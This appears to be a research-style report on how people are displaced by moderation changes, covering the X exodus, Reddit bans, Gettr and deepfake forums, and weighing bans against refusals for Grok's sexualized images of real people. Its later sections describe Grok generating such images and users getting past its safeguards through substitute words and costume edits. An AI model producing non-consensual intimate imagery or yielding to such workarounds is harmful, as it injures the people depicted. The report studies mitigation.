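Academics' departures from X are the best documented. In *The Vibes Are Off*, Bisbee and Munger followed more than 15,700 accounts belonging to economists, political scientists, sociologists and psychologists. After Musk's purchase, fewer of these accounts were active and they wrote fewer tweets. The clearest break came around 18 November 2022, three weeks after the purchase, when Musk was about to restore Trump's account.

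Academics' activity on Twitter had been falling since 2021, and they usually tweet less during the winter break. Bisbee and Munger therefore compared each week with the same week a year earlier, and still found a marked drop. Verified accounts reduced their original tweets and quote tweets more than other accounts did, but not their replies and retweets. This suggests that the more prominent academics contributed less new material without necessarily leaving.

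Surveys also suggest that more people cut back on X than left it. Popular Science's *Elon Musk's management is killing Science Twitter* cites a Nature survey of nearly 9,200 researchers, in which over half said they had used X less in the previous six months but only about 7% said they had left. People with strong feelings about X may have been more likely to respond. SBS's *Why scientists are making a mass exodus from Elon Musk's X* reports a study of environmental experts, which found that only 52.5% were still active six months after the takeover. Some of the experts would presumably have stopped posting even without the takeover.

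Many of the early moves didn't last. In *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024) tracked academics for a year on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and found that the movement lost momentum after an initial surge. Bluesky had a million active users the day after it opened, nearly six times as many as two days earlier, but the number soon fell back to slightly above its old level.

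Bluesky later became more popular with researchers. In March 2025, it overtook X for the first time in the number of posts linking to research published that year, according to Times Higher Education's *X's dominance 'over' as Bluesky becomes new hub for research* (2025). X still had far more posts about research overall.

Hate on X may have led some users to leave. In a survey of scientists that PsyPost described in *Scientists say X (formerly Twitter) has lost its professional edge*, more than a quarter said they had moved to Bluesky because they saw a rise in extremism on X. Looser moderation could therefore change who uses X by driving away people who dislike what they see.

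Academics probably post few slurs, so their departure would hardly affect who produces most of the hate, but it could affect who gets attention. Suppose far-right accounts receive 10% of all retweets. If everyone else's retweets fall by 20% because people have left, the far-right share rises to about 12%, even if far-right accounts get no more retweets than before. Departures can't explain Barrie's finding that retweets rose for both far-right and general accounts in the first weeks after the purchase, but they could have mattered later.

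There is less evidence about people who stayed or came back. The exceptions are the newly active sympathizers in Barrie's study and the sample of reinstated accounts, about half of which had stayed silent. No study seems to have measured how much of the rise in hate came from people who stayed, people who returned and people new to X.

### What happened when Reddit banned hateful forums

In June 2020, Reddit banned about 2,000 forums for promoting hate, the opposite of what X later did. *The Great Ban* (Cima, Trujillo and colleagues, 2024) compared what 16,540 regular members of 15 of the most popular banned forums wrote elsewhere on Reddit in the seven months before and after the ban. Afterwards, 15.6% of them posted nothing. The rest became 6.6% less toxic on average, but a minority became much more toxic.

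In *Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*, Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2025) added a comparison group of about 17,000 people who used Reddit's large general forums but not the banned ones. Only about 2% of this group stopped posting, so the ban probably caused most of the departures. The new estimate of the fall in toxicity was 4.1%, which is more reliable than the earlier one because the comparison group helps separate the ban's effect from other events in 2020, such as the pandemic and the protests after George Floyd's murder.

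Roughly a third of the fall in average toxicity came from people leaving. On a scale from 0 to 1, those who left had an average toxicity score of 0.167 before the ban, compared with 0.147 for those who stayed and 0.150 for the two groups together. The departures alone would have lowered the average to 0.147. It fell further, to 0.141, because those who stayed became less toxic.

About 5% of users raised their average toxicity score by more than 0.1, which is about 70% of the group's usual level. Most users whose toxicity rose sharply did not comment much more than before, and only 16% of all users became both more toxic and more active. The two papers don't report what share of all toxic comments came from the most toxic users, so they can't show whether the ban made toxicity more or less concentrated.

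When members of r/The_Donald moved to their own site, daily posts fell by 55% and the number of active users by 65%. But the new site showed more signs of radicalization. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked at posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as "leftists" and "democrats". Just after the move, the proportion of these posts that was highly toxic rose by 42% compared with its earlier average. Members' use of "we" and "they" also suggested a stronger division between their own group and outsiders.

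The number of these toxic posts probably still fell, because the community posted so much less and a smaller share of its words referred to the targets. Word counts also can't show whether anyone's beliefs became more extreme. Members of a second banned forum, r/Incels, for men who say they can't find a partner, showed no clear change in toxicity after moving to their own site.

### Banned Twitter users on Gettr

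When Twitter suspended people, some went to Gettr, a similar network launched in July 2021. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 454 verified Gettr users whom Twitter had suspended with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. On an average day, 53% of the suspended users and 10% of the others were active on Gettr.

The Gettr users who still had Twitter accounts were at least as keen as the banned users, but they also posted on Twitter, where 69% of them were active on an average day. Data from Gettr alone would miss that activity and could make the banned users look unusually keen. The two groups wrote about similar subjects on Gettr and were about equally toxic there.

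People who used both platforms were more toxic on Twitter than on Gettr, with median toxicity scores of 0.09 and 0.04. Their tweets were more hostile when they mentioned accounts they seemed to disagree with, and Gettr had few such accounts. A ban may therefore reduce hostility partly by separating users from the people they like to attack.

The study leaves out people who gave up social media after a ban, so it can't show how many moved. Mekacher and colleagues also found changes in Gettr's Portuguese-language network before the riots in Brasília in January 2023, and warned that bans can strengthen poorly regulated platforms.

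Moving between AI tools should be easier than moving between social networks, because someone who switches image generators has no audience to rebuild and may get the same picture within minutes.

### Where people can go when an AI tool refuses

Someone who wants a sexualized picture of a real person can try another chatbot, a website or app built for undressing people in photos, or an open-weight model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its files, so anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer can't ban these users or see what they ask for, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals.

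These substitutes are plentiful. Fontana and colleagues review studies of 20 undressing websites and 29 undressing apps, and another study that found many downloadable models for depicting people without their consent. Indicator notes that people have also used Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make such pictures, and that Telegram users traded tips on getting explicit fakes out of Grok. One user complained that the public requests on X would ruin it for everyone and said people should stick to private groups. This evidence shows that alternatives exist, but it doesn't measure how many people switch to them after a refusal or a ban.

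*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is the best test of displacement so far. It examines how two events in spring 2025 affected three forums where people share these images. On 28 April, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such images, shut down after losing a key service provider.

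The researchers used each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how many posts its deepfake section would have had without the events. They weighted the other sections so that their combined activity matched the deepfake section's activity before the events. In three deepfake sections, activity after the events rose clearly above the estimate. The researchers withheld the names of two of the forums.

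| Section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | 3,294 | Unknown, because users are anonymous |
| Website A, AI and fakes | 737 | 111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 |

Two other sections of Website B, for fakes and celebrities, showed no clear change. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts on 4chan, about 86% asked for synthetic images, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

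Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved activity to other sites instead of suppressing it. Their evidence that other sites grew is stronger than their evidence that activity moved there, because they didn't follow individual users from MrDeepfakes. Over 23 weeks, Website A gained about 2,600 more newly active contributors than expected, while an earlier study had found only 1,880 contributors on MrDeepfakes in total. The 2,600 may include some people twice, since anyone who returned after two months without posting counted as newly active, but people moving from MrDeepfakes probably can't explain the whole increase.

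Better and cheaper AI tools are another possible cause, since they would increase activity in the deepfake sections but not in the ordinary pornographic sections used for comparison. Activity on Website A also began to rise in mid-March, before either event, and 4chan was offline for much of late April. The researchers saw no sign that the forums were removing images, so the study tests the threat of a law more than its enforcement. Still, people clearly kept sharing and requesting these images after the largest site closed.

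Displacement can also make an AI developer's figures misleading. Suppose 500 casual users each get one harmful image from a strict chatbot, while 100 determined users make 20 each with an open-weight model. The chatbot's developer loosens its refusals, and 50 of the determined users switch because the chatbot is more convenient. The chatbot's harmful images triple to 1,500, with heavy users making two-thirds of them, but the total across both tools is still 2,500.

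The developer could partly correct for this by tracking only accounts that were active before the change. To learn whether total misuse had risen, it would also need data from other tools, but nobody can collect complete records of what people do with open-weight models at home.

### Banning users or refusing requests

X at first threatened the users who requested sexualized Grok images and did not change the model. According to Ars Technica, X's safety team said the company permanently suspends accounts for illegal content, and that anyone who used Grok to make such content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content."

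Critics wanted the model to refuse to make the pictures. Senator Ted Cruz, who co-sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act, said X should add guardrails, though he was encouraged that the company was taking the violations seriously. Indicator objected that removal rules leave victims to report pictures that the generator could have been prevented from making. X's threat also covered only illegal content, and many of the pictures, which showed people in bikinis, may not be illegal everywhere.

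Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases of NSII from 839 users. The table applies three possible rules to those cases to give a rough idea of what bans could achieve.

| Rule | Cases prevented | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ban each user after a first confirmed case | 687 | 45% |
| Ban each user after a second confirmed case | 517 | 34% |
| Ban the nine most active users beforehand | 309 | 20% |

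The strictest rule still allows each of the 839 users one case, which leaves 687 to prevent. The two-case rule affects only the 170 repeat requesters. They had 857 cases and would keep two each, so the rule would prevent 517.

X couldn't have known in advance who the nine most active users would be, but banning just those nine after their second case would have prevented 291 cases, almost as many as banning them beforehand. Bans are therefore worthwhile because of a few heavy users, but more than half of the cases would remain even if X banned every user after their first case.

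These figures are upper limits for the recorded cases, because they assume that X spots every case at once and that nobody opens a new account. X's record on reports gives little reason to expect it to catch every case at once. In an earlier audit that Fontana and colleagues cite, researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and X had removed none of them after three weeks, though it quickly removed images they reported for breach of copyright.

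Automatic detection would also catch many people by mistake. The AI model that Fontana and colleagues used flagged 2,643 conversations, and their reviewer rejected 1,117 of them, or 42%. Someone banned by mistake can lose their account, rather than the one picture they would lose to a mistaken refusal.

But a perfect ban after the first case might have prevented more than 45% of all the NSII Grok made, because some people with one case in the sample probably had other cases outside it.

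Refusals would have to block 45% of these requests to prevent as many cases as a perfect ban imposed after each user's first, assuming nobody obtained the picture by trying again. Unlike the ban, refusals could also protect the first person a user targets.

Grok let all of these requests through after X tightened its limits in January, and many would be hard for a simple filter to catch. About 60% asked Grok to make clothing more revealing, sometimes by undoing a couple of buttons or making a dress transparent. In other cases, users supplied a picture of a costume and asked Grok to put it on someone. Fontana and colleagues also cite an audit of 43 incidents in which users got past the safeguards with substitute words. They recommend checking the whole conversation and both the original and edited images before Grok posts anything.

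A developer could use both refusals and bans. If X banned everyone after a second case, 1,009 cases would remain, two-thirds of them from people with only one case. Only better refusals can prevent those single cases. Bans would be more useful against people who keep rewording their requests until one works. Either method may send determined users to other tools, but a refusal leaves the account open, so the developer can still see what they try next.
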